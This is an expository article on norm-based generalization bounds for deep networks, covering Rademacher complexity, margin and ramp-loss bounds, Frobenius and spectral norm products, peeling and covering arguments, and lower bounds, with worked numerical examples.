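# Norm-based generalization bounds for deep networks: architecture, sample size and data dimension

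## What a generalization bound says and how weights are measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of labelled examples. The generalization gap is the network's error (or loss) on new data minus its error on those examples. A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the gap without testing on new data. Norm-based bounds, which date back to work by Peter Bartlett in 1998, compute the limit mainly from the sizes of the weights.

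The networks in question apply L layers in turn. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and every layer but the last then passes each coordinate through a simple function σ, the activation. The most common activation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out, the network computes

f(x) = W_L σ( … σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)) … ).

L is the depth, w is the width (the largest number of coordinates in any layer), n is the number of training examples, D is the number of coordinates in an input, and B is the maximum length of an input.

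### One function, then many

The theory assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. If someone picks a network without looking at the data, its training error is an average of n independent outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, that average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.007, or less than one percentage point.

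This argument fails for a trained network, because training picks the network using the same examples used to measure its error. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds at once for every function in a class, and so also for whichever one training returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets this out in detail. For a finite class of N functions, the limit on the gap becomes √((ln(2N) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). Because N enters only through its logarithm, a larger class raises the limit only slightly unless N is astronomically large.

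A network can have a small gap and a large error. One that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is wrong about 90% of the time on both training images and new ones, so its gap is close to zero. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) stress in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that uniform convergence rules out serious overfitting but does not protect against underfitting. They also consider it unsettled, after much investigation, whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks at all.

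### Rademacher complexity

Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so counting functions no longer works. The standard replacement is Rademacher complexity, for which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds. Take n examples z₁, …, z_n and flip a fair coin for each, which gives random signs ε₁, …, ε_n equal to +1 or −1. Find the function in the class G whose values line up best with the signs, and average the result over coin flips and samples:

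R_n(G) = E [ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ ε_i g(z_i) ].

The complexity is 0 for a class with a single function, since the signs average out, and 1 for a class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every pattern of signs.

The theorem that most of this literature starts from appears in the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* in the following form. If the functions in G take values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every g in G satisfies

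mean of g on new data ≤ mean of g on the sample + 2 R_n(G) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

When g is a network's loss, the last two terms together bound the gap. The final term is again about 0.007 in the CIFAR-10 example, so the bound on the gap depends almost entirely on R_n(G).

*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) explains how the factor 2 arises in the proof. The proof replaces the unknown mean on new data with the average over a second sample of n fresh examples. The gap then becomes an average of differences, one for each pair of an old and a fresh example. Both members of a pair come from the same distribution, so swapping them at random multiplies their difference by a random sign but changes nothing on average. Splitting the signed differences into an old half and a fresh half gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity. The square-root term accounts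 for random variation in the sample. Changing one example can move the largest gap by at most 1/n, so that gap is rarely far from its average.

Berner and colleagues also give a lower bound of the same order, up to a term of about 1/√n, so Rademacher complexity is close to the right measure of the worst gap in a class. When a bound of this type is far too large, the cause is the choice of class or a crude estimate of its complexity.

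### Why counting weights fails

A parameter-counting bound grows with the number of weights and depends on their size only through logarithms. For example, if each weight is stored in 32 bits, a network with 1,649,402 weights can be any of 2 to the power 52.8 million functions. With 50,000 training images, the finite-class formula then limits the gap to about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit is useless, and theorists call such a bound vacuous. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 18 million images. Berner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The parameter count is also unreliable for small models. Zhao gives the example of the family sign(sin(ax)), which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labels on suitably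 placed points.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed by experiment that a cleverer proof would not rescue the approach. They took standard image networks, replaced the training labels with random ones, and trained again with the same settings. Without added regularization, a small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either random or true labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance, with the random labels and 85.75% with the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted the training data when pure noise replaced the images.

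The generalization gap was about 90 points with random labels and 14 with true ones, although the architecture and the number of examples were the same. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, and holds for every data distribution, must therefore be at least about 0.9 in both cases. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have the same problem if the class contains every setting of the weights, because a class that can fit random labels has complexity close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + D weights that can fit any labelling of n distinct points in D dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

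The remaining option is to shrink the class, and limiting the size of the weights is a natural way to do it. In the one-layer case, each function multiplies an input x by a weight vector v of length at most A. The best v for a given set of signs points along the sum of the signed inputs, so the complexity is A/n times the average length of that sum. Random signs make the cross terms cancel on average, so the sum has typical length at most B√n and the complexity is at most AB/√n. This limit doesn't depend on the number of coordinates D, so it is the same for a model with a million weights as for one with ten, provided A and B are the same.

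In the same experiment, the Inception network still fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights. Keeping the weights moderately small therefore does not by itself explain generalization, and the norm-based bounds that researchers have since computed for realistic networks are usually vacuous too.

### Margins and the ramp loss

Classification error does not depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling the last weight matrix doubles its norm and every score, but changes no predicted label. The norm therefore has to be compared with a quantity that scales the same way. That quantity is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. If a photograph of a cat gets 2.0 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 0.6.

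The ramp loss turns margins into a loss between 0 and 1. For a chosen threshold γ > 0 it equals

- 1 if the margin is negative,
- 1 − margin/γ if the margin lies between 0 and γ,
- 0 if the margin exceeds γ.

With γ = 1 the cat photograph has ramp loss 0.4, although the network labels it correctly. Every misclassified example has ramp loss 1, so the average ramp loss on new data is never below the classification error there. This is the step that carries a bound on real-valued scores over to a bound on mistakes. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, state the result as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

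error on new data ≤ average ramp loss on the sample + 2 R + 3 √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses, computed on the actual sample.

The bound depends on γ through the slope of the ramp. The ramp loss changes at most 1/γ times as fast as the margin, so a standard lemma bounds R by the complexity of the margins divided by γ. A larger γ makes the complexity term smaller but the ramp loss on the sample larger, since more examples fall short of the threshold. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the scores, so doubling γ as well leaves the bound unchanged.

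### Three norms of one matrix

Length is an obvious measure of a weight vector's size, but there are several ways to measure the size of a matrix, and the choice matters a good deal in what follows. Let A be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for A is √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50, or 7.07. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For A this is 6.71, reached when it sends (1, 1), of length 1.41, to (3, 9), of length 9.49. The (2,1) norm belongs to a family that Xu and Wang (2018), in *Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, define by taking the p-norm of each column and then the q-norm of the results. With p = 2 and q = 1 this is the sum of the column lengths, which for A is 5 + 5 = 10. Bartlett and colleagues apply it to the transpose,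 which gives the sum of the row lengths, where each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. For A this sum is 3 + √41, or 9.40.

| Norm | Matrix A | Identity matrix of width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 6.71 | 1 |
| Frobenius | 7.07 | 32 |
| (2,1), of the transpose | 9.40 | 1,024 |

The three norms are close for a small matrix but far apart for a wide one that stretches many directions equally, as the last column shows. The squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm measures this spread. This ratio is one version of the effective rank, a smoothed count of the directions in which a matrix has non-negligible size. It is 1.1 for A and 1,024 for the identity.

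Many bounds measure a layer's distance from a reference matrix. The analyst must fix this matrix before training and often uses the initial weights. If the reference for A has rows (3, 0) and (4, 4), the difference has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, so all three norms of the difference are 1. When the reference is the initial weights, a layer whose weights barely change during training can contribute little to the bound, even if those weights are large.

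### The product of spectral norms

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. For a network it has an easy upper limit. Let s₁, …, s_L be the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and feed in two inputs x and x′. After the first matrix the two vectors are at most s₁ times as far apart as before. The ReLU cannot increase the distance, because its own Lipschitz constant is 1. The second matrix multiplies the distance by at most s₂, and so on up the network, which gives

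distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L · distance between x and x′.

In a deep network, a small change in each layer's spectral norm can change this product greatly. With 20 layers of spectral norm 1.0, the product is 1, and two images at distance 0.01 get scores at most 0.01 apart. With 20 layers of spectral norm 1.5, the product is 1.5²⁰, about 3,325, and the same two images could get scores up to about 33 apart.

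The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the two can be equal only if each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous layer's most stretched output points. For example, a 20-layer network without activations could alternate between two matrices, one that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and one that does the reverse. Every spectral norm is 2, so the product is about a million, but each pair of layers cancels out and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

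The formulas so far leave out bias terms, the constants that practical networks add in each layer. Biases cancel in f(x) − f(x′), so the Lipschitz inequality still holds, but limits on the size of the output do not. Xu and Wang divide the first layer of a small network by 100, biases included, and multiply the second by 100. The product of norms stays the same while the output rises by 99. Since 100 could be any number, a limit on the product of norms alone leaves the Rademacher complexity infinite. Carrying a constant coordinate 1 through every layer, as part of the weight matrix, fixes this. No hidden layer's norm can then fall below 1, which prevents the rescaling, though the matrices in the bound differ slightly from the network's own.

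### Covering numbers and intrinsic dimension

The remaining tool reduces an infinite set to a finite one. The covering number of a set at radius r is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it. Some versions require the centres to lie in the set itself, but *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this changes the radius by at most a constant factor. A cover of a class of networks gives a finite list such that every network in the class nearly agrees, on the sample, with one on the list. The logarithm of the list's length then replaces the logarithm of the number of functions used in the bound for a finite class, and Dudley's integral combines the covering numbers at all radii into an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and colleagues cover a whole layer at a time, which avoids the factor of √k that appeared in earlier proofs for k classes.

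Covering numbers also apply to the data, where they depend heavily on dimension. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the standard illustration. Filling the unit interval at spacing 0.01 takes 100 points, and filling a five-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes 10¹⁰. CIFAR-10 images have D = 3,072 coordinates, so filling their whole space this way would be infeasible. But real data may vary in far fewer independent directions, and the number of these is the intrinsic dimension d. Photographs of one object on a turntable under a dimmable lamp have d = 2 at any resolution, because the angle and the brightness determine every pixel. For smooth d-dimensional data, the logarithm of the covering number grows like d · ln(1/r) as the covering radius r shrinks, and D does not appear in the rate.

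The Lipschitz constant determines how fine the cover must be. Suppose the turntable photographs correspond to points in a unit square, and the cells covering it must be small enough that a network's scores change by at most about 0.1 within each cell. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 needs roughly 10 cells per direction, or 100 in all. For the 20 layers with norm 1.5, the product of norms allows the constant to be as large as 3,325, which would require about 33,000 cells per direction, or a billion in all.

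## Bounds from the product of Frobenius norms

In the 1990s, learning theory suggested that a network needs a number of training examples at least proportional to its number of weights. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proved that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. His networks use sigmoid units, whose activation function is a smooth, bounded step.

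In the conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett requires the absolute values of the weights entering each unit to add up to at most A. A training example counts as "distinctly correct" if the network labels it correctly with a score of size at least γ. With high probability, the error on new data is at most the fraction of training examples that are not distinctly correct, plus a term that for fixed γ scales as

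(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(ln D / n),

where c is a constant and further logarithmic factors are ignored. The number of units does not appear. A two-layer network with unlimited units has infinite VC dimension, so a VC bound is useless for it, but this bound still applies.

An approximation result that Bartlett takes from Maurey removes the number of units from the bound. A unit receives a weighted combination of the previous layer's outputs, with total weight at most A. Choosing k of those outputs at random, in proportion to their weights, and averaging them gives nearly the same combination. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, some choice has a mean squared error of at most about A²/k. With A = 2, 400 units are enough for a typical error of 0.1, however many the layer has.

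The dependence on depth is much worse. The exponent L(L+1)/2 is 3 for two layers, 15 for five and 55 for ten. If cA = 2, the term for five layers contains a factor of 2¹⁵, and the number of examples has to grow by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, to offset this.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, reduced the exponent to L with an argument that removes the layers one by one. Their theorem covers a family of norms, of which the Frobenius norm is the most familiar because weight decay penalizes its square. In the Frobenius case, the class consists of all ReLU networks f of any width that have one output and weight matrices with Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_L. The aim is to bound nR = E max Σ ε_i f(x_i), where R is the Rademacher complexity of the class and the maximum is over all f in it.

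**Remove the last layer.** The last weight matrix is a single row, and it multiplies the vector σ(g(x_i)) that arrives from below. For given signs, the best row of length M_L points along the sum of the signed vectors, as in the one-layer case. This leaves

M_L · E max ‖Σ ε_i σ(g(x_i))‖,

where the maximum now runs over the lower layers only.

**The next matrix reduces to one neuron.** Let g(x) = W h(x), where W is the next weight matrix, with Frobenius norm at most M, and h(x) is its input. Each row of W is a length times a direction. The ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = c σ(z) for every c ≥ 0, so the length factors out. The squared length of the vector sum is therefore a sum of one term per neuron, weighted by the squared row lengths. These weights add up to at most M², and the sum is largest when the neuron with the biggest term gets all the weight. For example, if two neurons match the signs with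 strengths 3 and 5, and M = 2, an even split gives √(2·9 + 2·25), or 8.2, while giving everything to the second neuron gives 10. A wider layer offers no advantage over the best single neuron, so the layer's width does not appear in the bound.

The next step removes the activation σ from the remaining expression, M · E max |Σ ε_i σ(u · h(x_i))|, where u is a unit vector. The contraction lemma does this and introduces a factor of 2. The signed sum of the u · h(x_i) is largest when u points along Σ ε_i h(x_i), so the bound becomes 2M · E max ‖Σ ε_i h(x_i)‖. Since h(x) is also the output of an activation, this is the expression from the first step with one layer fewer.

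**Repeat.** Each of the L − 1 remaining matrices contributes its norm and a factor 2. At the bottom only the inputs are left, and their signed sum has typical length at most B√n. Dividing by n gives

R ≤ 2^(L−1) · M₁ · M₂ · … · M_L · B/√n.

Later papers usually quote the factor as 2^L. Berner and colleagues state the same bound as C(2C)^(L−1)/√n when every Frobenius norm is at most C and B = 1. If the activation's Lipschitz constant is not 1, the bound is multiplied by that constant once per hidden layer, as in the general version in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the peeling step to convolutional and other sparse networks.

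### Where the factor 2 comes from

In its basic form the contraction lemma has no such factor. For an activation with Lipschitz constant 1,

E max Σ ε_i σ(f(x_i)) ≤ E max Σ ε_i f(x_i).

To see why, we can fix every sign except ε₁. Averaging over ε₁ then means choosing one function, f, for ε₁ = +1 and another, f′, for ε₁ = −1. The activation on x₁ enters only through the difference σ(f(x₁)) − σ(f′(x₁)), which is at most the distance between f(x₁) and f′(x₁). Because f and f′ can be swapped, some choice achieves this full distance without σ. Removing σ from this example therefore cannot lower the average, and the same argument applies to each remaining example in turn.

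Peeling needs a version of the basic lemma with an absolute value, because the length of a vector has no sign. The largest absolute value is at most the best match with the signs ε plus the best match with the opposite signs −ε. These two matches are equal on average because each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and applying the basic lemma to each gives the factor of 2. Neyshabur and colleagues show that this factor disappears when the limit applies to the absolute weights entering each unit and the activation is anti-symmetric, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z), which is not true of the ReLU.

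The peeling bound can be far larger than the complexity it bounds. If a network has 20 layers, each with Frobenius norm 1, and its inputs have length at most 1, then no output can exceed 1, so the complexity can't either. With 50,000 examples, the peeling bound is 2¹⁹/√50,000, or about 2,300.

### Which norms remove the width

The choice of norm matters for the second step. Suppose one limits only the Euclidean length of the weights entering each neuron. One can replace a layer's only neuron with 100 copies and add a neuron that averages them with weights of 1/100. If the network's output is never negative, it stays the same. The copies have the same incoming weights as the original, but the averaging neuron's weights have length 1/10, so the product of the norms falls tenfold. Repeating this makes the product as small as one likes. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that for three or more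 layers, this kind of limit gives no generalization guarantee unless the width is also limited.

With the Frobenius norm the trick gains nothing. The 100 copies multiply their layer's norm by 10, which exactly cancels the 1/10.

Neyshabur and colleagues also connect the product to weight decay. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive constant c and dividing the next by c changes neither the function nor the product of norms. It does change the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when all layers have the same norm. If that sum is S in a network with L layers, the product is at most (S/L)^(L/2). For example, if the squared weights of five layers sum to 20, the product is at most 4^2.5, or 32.

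### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the peeling steps but changed the quantity they apply to. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

n R ≤ (1/λ) ln E max exp(λ Σ ε_i f(x_i)).

They prove that a layer can come off inside the exponential. Its norm then multiplies the exponent, while the factor 2 stands in front of the expectation. After all the layers are gone, with P = M₁ · … · M_L, the bound is

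n R ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L · E exp(λ P ‖Σ ε_i x_i‖) ).

The logarithm turns 2^L into L ln 2. The right-hand side then splits into three terms:

- L ln 2/λ, the cost of the factors of 2,
- at most P B √n, from the average length of the signed sum,
- at most λ P² B² n/2, from the random variation in that length.

A large λ shrinks the cost of the factors of 2 but inflates the variation term. Choosing λ = √(2L ln 2)/(P B √n) makes the two equal, and dividing by n gives

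R ≤ (√(2L ln 2) + 1) · P · B/√n.

For the 20 layers of norm 1 above, the bound falls from about 2,300 to 0.028. The newer factor is smaller for three or more layers but slightly larger for two.

Golowich and colleagues considered replacing the exponential with a faster-growing function, whose inverse would shrink 2^L further. But the argument also needs the average of that function over the length of the signed inputs, which is hard to control for anything steeper than an exponential.

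The proof relies on the scaling property of the ReLU. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses the argument unchanged for activations with that property. For other activations, it has to approximate a family of rescaled activations at every layer, which adds a factor of √(ln n) and an error proportional to (L − 1)/n.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a version for Bartlett's type of constraint, where the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A. This version does not require a scaling property, and its bound is 2 · A^L · B · √(L + 1 + ln D)/√n. With five layers, the exponent of A is 5, compared with 15 in Bartlett's bound. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) applies a bound of the same form to regression with arbitrarily wide networks.

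All these theorems assume limits on the norms that are fixed before training, but in practice networks are trained without such limits. Golowich and colleagues note a standard fix, which is to apply the theorem to a series of limits, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, …, and divide the permitted failure probability δ among them. The trained network then satisfies one of the limits, and the bound loosens by only a factor of at most 2 and a small logarithmic term.

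### Removing the depth factor

The factor √L can also be removed under an extra assumption. Golowich and colleagues assume that the product of the spectral norms is at least some Γ > 0, in addition to the upper limit P on the product of the Frobenius norms.

A layer's Frobenius norm divided by its spectral norm is at least 1. Under the assumption, the product of these ratios is at most P/Γ, so in a deep network most of them must be close to 1. Among the first k layers, at least one has a ratio of at most (P/Γ)^(1/k), which is about 1.10 when P/Γ = 100 and k = 50. A matrix with a ratio near 1 has one singular value much larger than the rest, so replacing it with a rank-one matrix changes the network's output only slightly.

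A rank-one layer passes on a single number. The altered network is thus a network of at most k layers with one output, followed by a function of one variable with a limited Lipschitz constant. Functions of one variable have small covering numbers, and they add only logarithmic factors in n. Apart from those factors, the complexity is proportional to

√(k/n) + √(ln(P/Γ)/k),

and the full depth L no longer appears. The first term is the complexity of the k layers and the second is the error of the replacement. A choice of k near √n balances them, and the final bound is of order

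P · (B/γ) · √(ln(P/Γ)) / n^(1/4),

again up to logarithmic factors. The theorem takes the smaller of this and the earlier bound with √(L/n).

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples at the rate n^(−1/4), compared with four times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). With 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the depth-free bound is smaller than the depth-dependent one only for networks with more than about 220 layers. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is also demanding. If every layer has Frobenius norm 2, then P = 2^L and the bound again grows exponentially with depth.

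Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, later removed the depth factor in most cases without the slower rate. The proof divides the network into blocks of layers and applies the exponential argument to one block at a time. Between blocks it uses the fact that the product of spectral norms limits the size of the outputs, which keeps random variation smaller than the Frobenius norms alone would suggest. The resulting bound is

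R ≤ 15 · P · (B/√n) · √(ρ₀ + ρ₁ + … + ρ_(L−1)),

where ρ_j is the product of the spectral limits of the first j layers divided by the product of their Frobenius limits, and ρ₀ = 1. If each layer's spectral norm is at most half its Frobenius norm, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. The explicit dependence on depth returns only when nearly all the early layers are close to rank one. The constant 15 is large, though. In the example with ratio one half, Sellke's bound is numerically smaller than the one with √L only beyond about 300 layers.

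### The depth and width that remain in the product

None of these refinements changes P, which depends heavily on the architecture. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) give a simple example in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, where every weight matrix has spectral norm 1, with r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so each layer has Frobenius norm √r, and P, the product over L layers, is r^(L/2). Since the bound contains P/√n, the number of examples n has to grow as r^L.

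For r = 10 and L = 5, each layer's Frobenius norm is 3.16 and their product P is 316. For the same bound, the network needs 10⁵ = 100,000 times as many examples as one of the same depth whose layers have rank one. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, P/√n is 1.41, so for B = γ = 1 the bound is vacuous even without the depth factor. Yet no layer of this network lengthens any vector, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

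| Depth L | Factor from peeling, 2^(L−1) | Factor from the exponential argument, √(2L ln 2) + 1 | Product of Frobenius norms for r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 | 316 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 6.3 | 10 billion |

The exponential argument solves the problem in the second column, but the last column grows even faster. Width does not appear in the formula, but it still affects the bound through the product of Frobenius norms. For example, the identity matrix of width 1,024 has a Frobenius norm of 32, so five such layers have a product of about 34 million.

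### A network one neuron wide

Could a better proof avoid the product altogether? For a class defined only by limits on the norms, Golowich and colleagues show that it cannot, and their example is tiny. Let each layer have one neuron, so that each weight matrix is a single number of size at most M_j, and let all n inputs equal B. Set every weight to its limit, with a positive sign in all layers but the last. ReLUs then change nothing, and the output is +PB or −PB depending on the sign of the last weight. The best choice follows the majority of the random signs, so the complexity is at least PB/n times the average of |Σ ε_i|, or about

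0.8 · P · B/√n.

A matrix with one entry has the same Frobenius and spectral norm, so the example applies to both norms. Any upper bound that holds for all networks within the given limits, and for all inputs of length at most B, must contain the product.

This matches the upper bound except for the factor √L, which is unnecessary for a slightly larger class of thin networks. In this class, every layer has one neuron, the first layer takes a whole vector as input, and a ReLU follows every layer, including the last. Each network computes the same function as a single ReLU neuron whose weight vector has Euclidean norm at most P, so the complexity of the class is of order PB/√n at any depth. Golowich and colleagues use this class to argue that a satisfactory analysis should not depend on depth when the product of norms is fixed.

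The lower bound depends on the data and the loss. Golowich and colleagues use an unbounded loss proportional to the score. With the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1, the same networks on the same identical inputs have complexity of at most about 1.1/√n, however large P is. The complexity can be much larger if the n inputs are perpendicular to each other. Suppose all the labels are positive and the first weight vector can have any direction. Once P reaches γ√n/B, a thin network can give any chosen subset of the examples a margin of γ and the rest a margin of 0, so the complexity of the ramp losses is about one half. This construction requires an input dimension of at least n.

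For inputs with few coordinates, Neyshabur and colleagues instead take the 2^D points whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 and give each point its own hidden neuron. The network can then produce every labelling of the points with margin 1, and the product of its Frobenius norms is about 2^D, up to factors logarithmic in the number of points. The sample must therefore grow at least in proportion to the product, whereas the sample size given by the upper bound grows in proportion to its square.

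Which norms the product must include is also an open question. In the example with r = 10 and L = 5, the class of networks with Frobenius norms up to √10 contains a one-neuron network with a weight of √10 in every layer. That network reaches the product of 316, but each of its layers stretches its input by a factor of 3.16, which no layer of the original network does. If the class also requires spectral norms of at most 1, the one-neuron example gives a product of only 1. The lower bound therefore does not rule out a much smaller bound for the original network.

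Spectral norms cannot simply replace Frobenius norms in the formula. Golowich and colleagues show that if only the spectral norms are limited, the complexity can grow as √w, although for more than one layer their construction needs an activation that takes the maximum over neurons. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and only the spectral norms of the others, with no dependence on depth or width. However, for the class of functions behind that bound, the number of examples needed is exponential in the squared norm divided by the squared accuracy, and a matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. With norm 1 and accuracy 0.1, that is 2¹⁰⁰ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

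## Bounds from spectral norms and margins

Two groups in 2017 avoided the large product of Frobenius norms by proving bounds that multiply only the spectral norms. Limits on the spectral norms alone cannot control a wide layer, so both bounds still contain a larger norm, but it enters through a sum over the layers rather than a product.

Bartlett and colleagues measure each layer in two ways. Let s_i be the spectral norm of W_i, and let b_i be the sum of the row lengths of W_i − M_i, where M_i is the layer's reference matrix. This sum is the (2,1) norm of the transposed difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

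error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + (B/(γ√n)) · S · (Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

where S = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L, and the last two terms omit constants and logarithms.

S is the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so BS/γ is the ratio of the largest score the network could produce to the margin it achieves. The correction factor after S grows with each layer's distance from its reference matrix. If every layer has the same ratio b_i/s_i = ρ, this factor equals L^(3/2) · ρ, which grows polynomially with depth. The width appears only in the logarithms and, indirectly, in b_i.

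The improvement over the product of Frobenius norms depends on depth. If each layer again has ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, now with width 1,000 and M_i = 0, then each b_i is at most √(1,000 · 10) = 100. With five layers, the correction is at most 1,118, about the same as the older bound's factor of 316 × 3.6 ≈ 1,138. With ten layers, it is at most 3,162, compared with 100,000 × 4.7 = 470,000 in the older bound.

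The choice of reference matrix can matter as much. Bartlett and colleagues use zero for AlexNet, a convolutional image network from 2012, and suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their own input. If a trained layer has 1,000 rows of norm 1, each a distance of 0.01 from its initial value, then b_i is 10 when the reference is the initial weights and 1,000 when it is zero. The choice does not affect S, which always uses the full weights.

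### Covering the network layer by layer

The proof covers the class with a finite list of networks, starting with a single layer. The size of a set of vectors here is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths, so the n inputs together have size at most B√n.

A layer's outputs on the sample are a weighted sum of simple pieces, each of which feeds one input coordinate to one neuron with a plus or a minus sign. There are at most 2w² such pieces. After rescaling every piece to size 1, the absolute values of the weights in the sum add up to at most b · B√n, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to each row. This is where the sum of row lengths enters the bound. Maurey's argument, which Bartlett had used in 1998 to remove the number of units, now applies to the whole matrix. Averaging k randomly chosen pieces reproduces the outputs with an error of at most b · B√n/√k. To reach an error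 of t, it is enough to take k = b²B²n/t², and each of the k choices has at most 2w² options. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore at most about

(b²B²n/t²) · ln(2w²).

A reference matrix only shifts the whole list by a fixed amount, so its length stays the same.

Next comes the error that one layer passes to the others. Suppose the list reproduces the first layer's outputs with error t₁. The ReLU does not increase this error and the second matrix multiplies it by at most s₂, after which the approximation of the second layer adds t₂. By the end of the network the total is at most

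t₁ · s₂ ⋯ s_L + t₂ · s₃ ⋯ s_L + … + t_L.

The data entering layer i may also have grown by a factor of s₁ ⋯ s_(i−1). Both effects make layer i harder to cover, and together they contribute a factor of S/s_i, the product of every layer's spectral norm except layer i's own.

It remains to divide the permitted error t among the layers. If layer i gets a share α_i, the logarithm of the full list's length is at most

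(B²n/t²) · S² · ln(2w²) · Σ (b_i/s_i)²/α_i².

The sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3), and it then equals (Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))³. For two layers with ratios b_i/s_i of 1 and 8, the best shares are one fifth and four fifths, and the sum is 125, compared with 260 for an equal split.

Dudley's integral uses the square root of this logarithm, which is proportional to 1/t, so the integral contributes only a factor of ln n. The ramp loss contributes 2/γ. When the limits on the norms are fixed in advance, the complexity term with its constants is

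72 · ln(2w) · ln(n) · (B/(γ√n)) · S · (Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2) + 8/n,

where w also counts the input coordinates. A grid of possible limits then extends the result to networks trained without any, at the cost of further small terms.

### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound without covering numbers. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, bounds the average error of a network after random noise has changed its weights. The bound depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the noisy trained weights with a prior, a distribution that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. If the prior is Gaussian noise around zero with standard deviation σ, and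 the trained weights get noise of the same size, then

KL = (sum of squared weights)/(2σ²).

More noise therefore gives a smaller bound, as long as the network can tolerate it.

The first lemma returns from the noisy network to the original one. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. The difference between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. An example that the original network gets wrong has a noisy margin below γ/2, and a training example with a noisy margin below γ/2 has an original margin below γ. The original network therefore satisfies

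error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4√((KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

How much noise is allowed? Let u_i be the spectral norm of the noise in layer i, and suppose it is at most s_i/L. The second lemma limits the change in the output to

e · B · S · Σ u_i/s_i.

The constant e appears because the noise can raise each spectral norm by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L, and (1 + 1/L)^L is always below e. For example, noise of 0.1% in each of ten layers can change the output by at most 2.7% of BS.

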